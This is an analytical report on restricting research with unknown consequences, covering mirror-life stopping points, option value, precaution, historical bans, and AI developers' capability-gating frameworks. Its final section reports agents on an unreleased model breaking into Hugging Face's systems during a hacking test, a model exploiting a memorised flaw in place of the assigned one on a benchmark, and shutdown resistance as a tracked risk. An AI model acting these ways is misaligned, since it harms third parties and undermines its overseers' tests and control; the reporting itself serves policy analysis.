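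The fact that mirror organisms are still far off is also one of the better arguments for acting early. BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be working on them, so a ban on creating them would not close any laboratory or waste any investment. Flu researchers, by contrast, already had their modified viruses before the public debate began. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe told Ireland that many people think it is too early to intervene, and asked what signs they are relying on. It would help if sceptics said which technical advance would change their minds.

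Expert opinion is far from settled. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) reports on a workshop of 125 people. In a poll there, 36% said they did not know how risky mirror life was, and 42% were unsure about a prohibition.

### Where to stop along the way

Even people who agree that nobody should make a mirror organism disagree about the steps before it. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025) calls the *Science* statement "strong but incomplete" and objects that it could be read as allowing everything up to the last, nearly trivial step, or as forbidding any research that might one day help. Two of the paper's five authors, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had also signed the *Science* article. The objection is a little unfair, since the article names two components to prevent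 and several kinds of work to leave unrestricted, but the article doesn't address a wide range of work in between.

Evans and colleagues propose a series of stopping points at which scientists and the public would reassess the benefits and risks before going further. A good stopping point has to be obvious when someone crosses it, and it needs a reason that people will respect. They cite the line between editing a patient's body cells and editing cells that pass to descendants, which has lasted about 50 years. A rule that allows editing only for "serious" diseases is weaker, because people can keep broadening what counts as serious.

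The table combines their candidates with other proposals. Several of them concern the ribosome, the molecular machine that a cell uses to make proteins.

| Possible line | Main drawback | Who favours it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Gives up useful research on normal biology | Listed by Evans and colleagues as a point to reassess |
| Building a mirror ribosome | May give up an easier way to make mirror drugs | Evans and colleagues suggest it for now |
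| A complete mirror genome or set of mirror proteins | Allows much of the groundwork | Adamala and colleagues |
| Enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane | Very close to a living cell | A fallback for some who would allow the ribosome |
| A mirror cell that cannot reproduce, or cannot do so outside the laboratory | Others could remove the safeguard | Listed by Evans and colleagues, rejected by Adamala and colleagues |
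| Any mirror organism | Leaves every precursor open | Nearly everyone, as a minimum |

The mirror ribosome is the most contested of these. A mirror cell could not live without one, and it would be easy to tell whether a team had made one. But drug developers could use one to produce mirror proteins without any living cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one, but that he could accept its use in manufacturing if nobody ever put one into a cell.

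Whether to ban making a mirror ribosome depends largely on how hard the remaining steps to mirror life would be. If they would take decades of difficult research, a ban would sacrifice some medical benefits and add little safety. If they would come quickly, the ribosome might be the last convenient place to stop. Participants raised both possibilities at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Ellington, who had thought the alarm came too early, suggested at the workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

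A ban on the end product alone is simple and would restrict almost no research, but it relies heavily on intent. A company could make one component after another for good medical reasons and truthfully say that it never aimed at mirror life. Once all the components existed, someone with worse intentions could finish the job. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply to Evans and colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the same criticism of the stopping points they propose, since deliberation among responsible researchers does not deal with people who want to cause a catastrophe. Adamala and colleagues want anyone trying to create mirror life to face several difficult, slow and expensive steps, which only limits on precursors can ensure.

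Pausing research before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, with a review once the immune experiments have results, looks like the best of these options. It would let existing work on mirror molecules continue, and an inspector could check compliance. Delaying the pause until someone has made a complete mirror genome or protein set would rely heavily on the last few steps being hard. The pause would need a named body to run the review.

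### Recommendations and rules in 2025 and 2026

The first collective response came at Asilomar in February 2025, where nearly 100 people signed an appeal against creating mirror life, according to Think Global Health. The appeal allowed an exception if future research convincingly showed that mirror life would not pose severe risks. In June, the Institut Pasteur in Paris brought together nearly 100 experts, funders and officials, and the scientists and ethicists there considered the risks significant.

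The US National Academies held their workshop in September 2025. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that Smith directs and several of Smith's co-authors on the warning advise, paid for it. But speakers disagreed about the threat, one said it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk, and the published proceedings contain no consensus recommendation.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, Ireland reports. Several American funders have ruled out paying for work aimed at mirror life or have told synthetic biologists to avoid enabling it. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* calls for funders to screen proposals together and for countries to adopt an international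 norm that keeps research well short of mirror life.

WHO's February 2026 document described catastrophic harm as plausible and noted that some scientists want to prevent mirror ribosomes, but it did not call for a ban. The following month, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* (2026) proposed a global forum to define red lines well before mirror life becomes feasible. The board, which advises the UN Secretary-General, warned that further progress could lower the cost and so allow a wider range of people to try. In July, according to kz24.news, RAND published a strategy that aims to keep anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. Specialists met again in Singapore in September.

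The American policy of July 2026 goes beyond advice and bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It contains no mention of mirror ribosomes or genomes, so these precursors are left to case-by-case judgment.

According to 虎嗅网, no government had passed a law banning mirror-life research as of September 2026. A funding ban may work better for mirror life than it does for flu viruses, because a small laboratory can modify a virus, while a mirror-life project costing half a billion dollars would be hard to carry out without public money or investors willing to be associated with it. A funding ban will become less effective as the components become cheaper.

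## Arguments for and against prohibiting work with unknown consequences

Regulators often have to rule on an experiment before anyone can reliably estimate its risk, and mirror bacteria are an extreme case. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, often with forests, pollution or nuclear weapons in mind. Their arguments for restraint are good, but most support something weaker than a permanent ban.

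### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Two economics papers from 1974 started this line of thought. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who cuts down a forest can't change course later, whereas a planner who leaves it standing can still build the road next year. The argument has three premises:

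1. One choice is irreversible and the other keeps both options open.
2. Better information about the consequences will arrive whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step.
3. A decision-maker who has waited can act on that information.

Waiting therefore has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value. An analyst who replaces every uncertain benefit with its average leaves this value out. Henry proved that this mistake leads people to make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't dislike risk.

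*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gave a partly hypothetical example about a wild relative of corn in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Plant breeders might use it to create perennial corn, but only if its habitat survives. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the land would bring this benefit and a 90% chance that developing it would bring future benefits. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from development and $0.76 billion from preservation. Keeping the choice open was still worth $328 million, so development made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

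The same reasoning applies to a risky experiment. Suppose the experiment has a value of 10 if it is harmless and −1,000 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 0.5%. Doing it now has an expected value of 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000, or 4.95. If a study first showed whether the experiment was harmful, the scientists could cancel a harmful one. After subtracting 1 for the study, the expected value would be 0.995 × 10 − 1, or 8.95. The table gives some variations.

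| Decision | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Never do the experiment | 0 |
| Do it now | 4.95 |
| Do a perfect study first, at a cost of 1 | 8.95 |
| Do a study that misses one harmful case in five | 7.95 |
| Do a perfect study, but lose half the benefit through the delay | 3.98 |
| Wait without learning anything, then do it | 4.95 at best |
| Wait without learning anything until better containment limits the harm to 100 | 9.45 |

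Waiting for information gains nothing if only the experiment can reveal the truth. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this dependent learning and accepted that it reverses the usual conclusion, because it strengthens the case for at least some development. They thought it was fairly rare in environmental decisions, since a botanist can study a plant's medicinal properties without clearing the forest. It is probably more common in dangerous research, as the case of mirror bacteria suggests. Waiting may still make sense if safeguards are improving, which is why the last row of the table has the highest value.

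The result supports delay while someone is learning or building better protection, but not prohibition as such. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, and that people should then weigh those reduced benefits against the costs as usual. In this example, a ban without any accompanying study would give up 4.95.

That conclusion depends on the 0.5% figure, and people lack such figures when the consequences are unknown. The experiment breaks even at a risk of just under 1%. If experts can agree only that the risk is between 0.1% and 5%, the experiment's value is between 8.99 and −40.5, and no one can use the calculation to decide whether to proceed. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that waiting can still help in such cases if it reveals the probabilities, but gains nothing if they will never be known.

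Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where governments that wait for better science allow more warming in the meantime. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, adds that reversibility is a matter of degree and that delaying can mean missing an important opportunity. Economists disagree about how general the irreversibility effect is. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. The effect may also be small in practice. A study of Costa Rican forests, described in the OECD chapter, found that it mattered considerably less than ordinary disagreements about the forests' value.

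### Precaution and its limits

People arguing for a ban often cite the precautionary principle first, but different versions of it require very different things. Sunstein (2003) compared several in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That is hard to object to, and it doesn't require anyone to prohibit anything. Under the UN's much stricter World Charter for Nature of 1982, activities should not go ahead when people do not fully understand their possible harms. A group of environmentalists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

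A ban on research with unknown consequences depends on a strict version of the precautionary principle, under which nobody may do an experiment that might cause serious harm unless its supporters have proved it safe. Sunstein, an American law professor, objects that this principle also forbids refusing the experiment, because refusal might cause serious harm too and nobody has proved it safe. If a study of a virus could start an outbreak or lead to a vaccine, the strict principle forbids both doing the study and not doing it.

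Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they see only some of the risks. They mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size, they tend to believe nature is benign, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. A laboratory accident is easier to picture than the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived two years earlier.

This objection is convincing against a principle meant to cover every decision, but much weaker against a rule for a narrow class of cases. Sunstein later proposed two such rules in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under the first, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later, as in the economists' argument about forests. Under the second, when an outcome could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

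Limiting precaution to catastrophes works only if most of the possible catastrophes would follow from the same choice. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, argue that very powerful AI doesn't meet this condition, because it might cause a disaster but in the right hands might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Someone who treats human extinction as infinitely bad therefore faces an infinite potential loss whether or not the AI is built, and can't choose between the two. Research on natural flu viruses raises the same problem. Mirror bacteria are a more one-sided case, because nobody has identified a catastrophe that they would prevent. Precaution gives a fairly clear answer there, mainly because people would lose so little by not creating them.

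### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

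Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at stopping individual criminals and settling conflicts between states. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

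One of Bostrom's categories, technologies with a hidden risk, fits unknown consequences particularly well. Even careful and cooperative people would go ahead with such a technology and be wrong. Nuclear weapons research shows how that could happen. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and luckily they were right. But physicists at the same laboratory later made a serious mistake about Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. They predicted a yield of 6 megatons, and at most 8, because they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not take part in the reaction. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons.

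Bostrom rejects stopping all invention, since a permanent end to it would be a catastrophe in itself. The alternative is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. For instance, Bostrom would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth an easier route to the bomb. Even if someone will eventually develop every possible technology, it helps to develop the protective ones first.

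But a selective ban needs some warning of which research is dangerous. If the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, nobody can avoid the black ones, so Bostrom has to add that the balls differ in texture, which gives a clue to their colour. The hypothesis therefore supports restricting research that people have a specific reason to fear, but gives almost no guidance on research that nobody knows anything about. Bostrom also discusses whether a particle accelerator could turn the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists put the chance at practically nothing, but their analysis could contain a hidden flaw, as the Castle Bravo calculation did. If the mere possibility of such a flaw justified a ban, it would justify banning nearly every experiment that creates new conditions.

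Bostrom also doubts that bans would hold in the worst cases. In his example, anyone could make a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, and the United States responds by banning nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Physics students would wonder why, some would work out the reason, and scientists in other countries would discover the method independently. Preventing disaster would then take constant surveillance of everybody, which Bostrom describes in some detail while setting aside most of the objections to it. One laboratory's caution would achieve little if less careful laboratories later did the same work. Anyone who takes the hypothesis seriously should probably care more about international enforcement than about any one country's list of prohibited experiments.

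### The unilateralist's curse

Another argument for restraint applies whenever several groups can each act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want to do good but judge an action's value with some error. If the action is in fact harmful, the person who overrates it most may still take it. For example, many people could have released European rabbits in Australia before Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two in 1859. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

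If each of *N* groups has an independent probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the probability that at least one does is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose that 20 laboratories could each do a harmful experiment and that each has a 5% chance of misjudging it. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, even if none of them is reckless. With five laboratories it would be about 23%, and with 50 about 92%.

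The 64% figure depends on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. Scientists read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 laboratories always reached the same verdict, the chance would fall to 5%, but any mistake would lead all of them to go ahead. Most fields presumably fall somewhere in between. The curse matters most when one experiment can do the damage, or when one publication lets everyone else repeat the work.

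Rather than a legal ban, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", by which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their evidence and discuss it. They could also demand a wider margin before acting. In one version of the model, a single laboratory should go ahead if its estimate of the value is above zero, but each of four laboratories should do so only if its estimate exceeds zero by at least the size of a typical error. Or they could vote and follow the result even if they privately disagree, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Under the assumptions above, the chance that a majority of the 20 laboratories would wrongly approve the experiment is about one in two billion. Real committees are less reliable because their members tend to make the same mistakes, but a group decision still removes most of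 the problem without a ban.

The curse also works in reverse. If any one of 20 reviewers can block a good experiment and each has a 5% chance of misjudging it, there is a 64% chance that someone blocks it. A treaty that countries can relax only by unanimous agreement has this problem, and a prohibited tier might too if every member of a committee must agree to lift it. A national law, however, may only move the original problem from researchers to countries, because the most optimistic country can allow what the rest forbid.

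The main objection is that many advances people now admire began with someone who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had conformed. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as a reason to reject the whole argument.

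Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that earlier scholars deferred so much to authority that a push towards acting alone did them good, whereas modern science rewards originality and may no longer need that push. This is plausible but hard to test. The objection is more persuasive for publishing ideas and exposing wrongdoing than for releasing organisms, because people can still argue against a bad idea after it is published.

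### Lost benefits and the need to learn

The simplest argument against prohibition is that most experiments with unknown consequences turn out to be harmless and some are very useful, so banning them all may do more harm than good. Prohibiting 100 experiments like the one described earlier would avoid an expected harm of 500 but give up an expected benefit of 995. Winter and Bullock give the example of nuclear power. They think excessive rules kept this clean source of energy expensive, and that the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

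Supporters of a ban can reply that it often only delays a benefit, while the harm it prevents may be irreversible. Even if the knowledge comes later, though, it won't help patients who die in the meantime. Supporters can also reply that a good record is weak evidence of safety. There is a 61% chance that all 100 of those experiments would be harmless, and many people would then conclude that the caution had been pointless. A clean record would be just as likely if the worst outcome were −10,000 instead of −1,000, but each experiment would then have been a very bad bet.

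A related objection is that scientists can't measure a danger they are not allowed to study. A ban imposed because the risks are unknown would then last indefinitely, since no one could gather the evidence needed to lift it. This would happen only if the evidence had to come from the prohibited work itself. The polyoma tests of the 1970s could go ahead because the American guidelines permitted them, but the guidelines provided no way to permit experiments on the prohibited list. People drafting a ban could avoid much of this problem by identifying and funding safe experiments that would provide evidence about the danger.

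### Vague borders and research nearby

A ban on work with unknown consequences is likely to define that work vaguely because the consequences are unknown. Cautious scientists then avoid anything the ban might cover, and society loses research that nobody meant to forbid. The American suspension of funding in 2025 caused such losses directly by stopping tuberculosis projects along with the experiments that had caused alarm.

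*Forbidden Knowledge*, a 2005 paper in *Science* by the sociologist Joanna Kempner and colleagues, reports interviews with 41 researchers at leading American universities about work that people in their fields avoid. Nearly half felt constrained by formal rules, but most felt more affected by informal limits, such as the reactions they expected from colleagues, editors and activists. Some limits were unspoken, so researchers could discover them only by crossing them. Kempner later surveyed 82 scientists whose federal grants had come under political attack. About half had begun removing controversial words from their applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics.

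These are small studies, and the second concerned research on subjects such as sex and drug use, not dangerous experiments. They are good evidence that pressure spreads beyond its target, but weaker evidence against a legal ban, because a clear written rule might worry people less than an unspoken one. With a limit that an inspector can check, such as 14 days of embryo culture, scientists know exactly what is still allowed. But the clearest limits are often the easiest to get around, as with a ban that covers only the finished mirror cell.

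### Work that moves and bans that stay

Opponents of prohibition argue that when one country bans an experiment, it gives up the benefits without removing the danger, because scientists elsewhere can still do it. Winter and Bullock make this argument about AI research, which they expect to continue in authoritarian states whatever democracies do.

How much risk moves abroad depends on how much of the work continues there and how carefully people do it. Suppose a ban stops 80% of the experiments and the other 20% move to foreign laboratories where each one is five times as dangerous. The total risk does not change. If each one is only twice as dangerous there, the ban cuts the risk by 60%. The objection is therefore strongest for cheap work that many countries want to do. It is weaker for work that needs rare skills or a lot of money, and it does not apply to a danger that exists only because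 one country's scientists are trying to create it.

Bans may also last longer than the reasons for them. Winter and Bullock argue that regulations are hard to change once institutions have grown up around them, and that governments are bad at predicting technology. Their example is a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. But the United States dropped its list of prohibited DNA experiments within six years, so officials can lift a ban when the evidence is good and the people affected keep asking. A law can also expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This prevents a forgotten ban from staying in force, but the rule may lapse while the danger remains.

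### Alternatives to a ban

Each alternative to a ban relies on someone having certain knowledge. The table lists that knowledge for each alternative, with prohibition in the last row for comparison.

| Approach | What people need to know | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staged experiments | That a small version would reveal the danger and could do only limited harm | The product can multiply, or the danger appears only at full scale |
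| Moratorium with exit conditions | What evidence would be enough, how to get it without the forbidden work, and who will judge it | The conditions are vague or impossible to meet |
| Special approval | How to tell the more dangerous projects from the others | Reviewers have to guess, or rely on what the applicant tells them |
| Liability | Who caused the harm, and whether they can pay for it | The damage exceeds the culprit's assets, or nobody can trace it |
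| Prohibition | That the danger is great compared with the benefit, and where the border lies | The work continues elsewhere, or the border is in the wrong place |

Staged experiments are the natural response to dependent learning. Fisher and Hanemann wrote that the right policy then depends on how much of the development people must carry out to learn the answer. Suppose a pilot at one-hundredth of full scale reveals whether the experiment in the earlier example is harmful. If the pilot can do only one-hundredth of the harm, the whole programme is worth about 9.9, more than a separate study. If the pilot can do all of the harm, as the release of a single self-copying organism might, the value falls back to 4.95. This is the main reason a staged approach suits a chemical plant or a drug trial better than a new pathogen.

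A moratorium with exit conditions allows time to gather evidence before deciding, so it is worth having only if someone is actually collecting that evidence. One weakness of the conditions for editing human embryos is that the final proof of safety requires a pregnancy. Whoever writes the conditions also has to choose what happens if the deadline arrives and the evidence is still unclear. It is better to settle this at the start, because supporters and opponents of the research will usually disagree about it.

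The value of special approval depends on how well reviewers can tell harmful experiments from harmless ones. A board that catches 90% of harmful experiments and wrongly rejects 20% of harmless ones raises the value of the example from 4.95 to 7.46, before the cost of the review. A board that catches only 30% and rejects half of the harmless ones lowers it to about 1.5, which is worse than allowing everything. Reviewers may well do better with familiar pathogens than with something unprecedented. Approval is probably the best general replacement for a ban where experts know the field, as NIH concluded for recombinant DNA.

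Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. Its great advantage is that officials don't have to predict the harm, because scientists and their insurers have a reason to do so themselves. But this incentive is too weak when the damage could exceed what a company can pay. In the example, a company with assets of 100 would lose only 100 even if it caused 1,000 of damage, so the experiment would look profitable to it up to a 9% risk of harm, while the limit for society is about 1%. The law could require insurance for the full amount, but insurers need some estimate of the risk to set a price. If every insurer refuses, the requirement becomes a ban in practice.

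Winter and Bullock propose that governments build the ability to regulate before they decide what to regulate. They want officials to hire experts, secure access to information and obtain flexible legal powers, while imposing very few limits on developers for now. They argue that this preparation takes years and that almost any amount of public money would be well spent on it. The proposal suits dangers that give some warning, provided officials can use the new powers in the time that warning allows. It offers little protection against a hidden risk that first appears when somebody runs the experiment.

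### Whether past restrictions held

Controls on cryptography are the clearest failure. In 1954 the United States classed cryptography as a munition, which made it a crime to export codes without permission, though research stayed legal at home. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and a practical method followed within two years. By the early 1990s activists were printing encryption algorithms on T-shirts, and the programmer Phil Zimmermann had put a free encryption program on the internet. In 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code is speech protected by the Constitution, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the controls. Until then American companies had to sell weaker products abroad, so the rules slowed the spread of strong encryption, but they could not stop it once businesses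 and private citizens also wanted it.

Nuclear secrets also leaked. The physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in the 1930s not to publish on chain reactions. Joseph Rotblat independently noticed in 1939 that a chain reaction might be possible. He told nobody at first, but changed his mind when war broke out and so helped to start the British bomb project. A 1946 American law made information about weapon design secret from the moment anyone created it. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949 with help from spies. Bostrom reports that it would have needed only another year or two without them. In the late 1970s, the staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it.

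Controls on nuclear material have worked much better than controls on nuclear knowledge. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Inspectors can look for the mines, reactors and enrichment plants. About 190 countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has had one. Alliances and the fear of retaliation also helped limit the spread of weapons, so nobody can tell how much the treaty achieved by itself.

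The treaties on chemical and biological weapons are a useful comparison because both prohibit the development of a whole class of weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties and an inspectorate. It sorts chemicals into three schedules by how much peaceful use they have, and it forbids research aimed at weapons but not chemistry in general. International investigators found that Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret programme for nearly two decades, with tens of thousands of staff working on anthrax, smallpox and plague.

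The scientists who agreed to the voluntary pauses in biology kept to them, but they were small groups who knew each other and expected to restart before long. All of these cases also leave out work that never began. A chemist who decided against a weapons project in 1998 would have left no record, so a list of known violations makes restrictions look less effective than they were. A list of known successes makes them look more effective than they were, because it can include restrictions that were violated in secret.

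Even with those gaps, the restrictions that worked best controlled something scarce that an inspector could find, such as uranium. Attempts to contain an idea, as with cryptography, mostly delayed its spread, sometimes by only a few years. Research that needs only published papers and ordinary equipment is much more like cryptography, so prohibiting it would probably only delay it too, though a few years' delay may be worthwhile if people use the time to prepare.

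## AI safety frameworks and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: gating by capability

Frontier AI developers mostly sort their models by capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities and sets out what the company will do when a model acquires them. The companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them, though a California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a federal law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, that would go much further and prohibit some AI systems because of their capabilities.

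### How a capability gate works

A gate stops training, internal use or release until the developer meets a condition. When the condition depends on capability, the procedure usually has five steps.

1. The company names a danger. It describes how a model could contribute to great harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, meaning the level of ability at which that harm would become substantially more likely.
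3. It tests the model. Staff give it questions and tasks, often using a version that rarely refuses, and compare the scores with a level they chose beforehand.
4. A committee decides whether the model has reached the threshold. The scores are evidence for this decision but do not settle it.
5. If the model has reached the threshold, the company applies safeguards against misuse, theft or harmful actions by the model itself. If the safeguards are not good enough, it holds the model back.

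OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this procedure to three groups of capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The danger must also be new compared with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, OpenAI must be able to measure the capability.

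That last condition excludes some of the least understood dangers. OpenAI treats a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown as a subject for research, because it does not think the threat is understood well enough to track as it tracks other dangers. A danger that is hard to measure may therefore have no gate of its own, even if it is as serious as the others.

### Three company frameworks

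The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which it grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels. A February 2026 rewrite dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

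Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

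Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to hurry would be greatest. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

OpenAI's framework has the clearest requirement to halt development. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each group of capabilities. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release and tighter security during development. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development". The framework therefore imposes a moratorium that ends when OpenAI meets a condition it wrote itself.

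In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has Critical Capability Levels for severe risks and, since April 2026, Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less severe ones. Its gates apply mostly to release. When a model could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, Google must find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model, but not before using it internally or developing it further. For models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, Google must also find the risk acceptable before "high-risk" internal use. Further development is conditional only on the security of the model's parameters,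 and Google can accept weaker security than it recommends if, for example, other companies protect similar models no better.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate on training | Delay in two competitive situations | Tighter security at High, full safeguards at Critical | Security of the parameters only |
| Gate on internal use | Public risk analysis within 30 days of finding a significantly riskier internal model | Some safeguards at High for cybersecurity, full safeguards at Critical | Review before high-risk use, for AI research and loss-of-control risks |
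| Gate on release | Regular risk reports that must justify the risks by the benefits | Adequate safeguards from High upwards | Review at every capability level |
| Required halt | Only in the two situations above | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No tier with an automatic halt |
| Who decides | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
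| Allowance for competitors | Can justify going ahead, with approval from the board and an oversight trust | Can lower the safeguards, under conditions | Can count towards finding the risk acceptable |

None of the three frameworks strictly prohibits any tier of work, because the company can always permit the work once it is satisfied with the safeguards. All three also let a company consider the risk that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI sets the most conditions for doing so. It must confirm that a competitor has released a comparable model without comparable safeguards, announce its own adjustment publicly, keep its protections stronger than the competitor's, and conclude that overall risk will not meaningfully increase. These allowances are understandable for a company acting alone, but they make the gates weakest when several companies are advancing quickly.

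### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had to apply its halt rule in August 2026. Shortly before, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its defences. It then found that another upcoming model, Astra, might be even better at hacking.

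Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

The decision took a little under four weeks.

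- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules.
- On 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused and the company's largest planned training run was on hold. Other training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter rules.
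- On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release.
- On 3 September it released the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two tests in the table.

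| Test | Task | Sol | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit 22 pieces of software similar to those OpenAI uses internally | 1 | 10 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, 226 challenges | 34 | 86 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks, 10 challenges | 6 | 9 |

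Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn 41 known browser flaws into attacks, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws published after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and found two previously unknown flaws.

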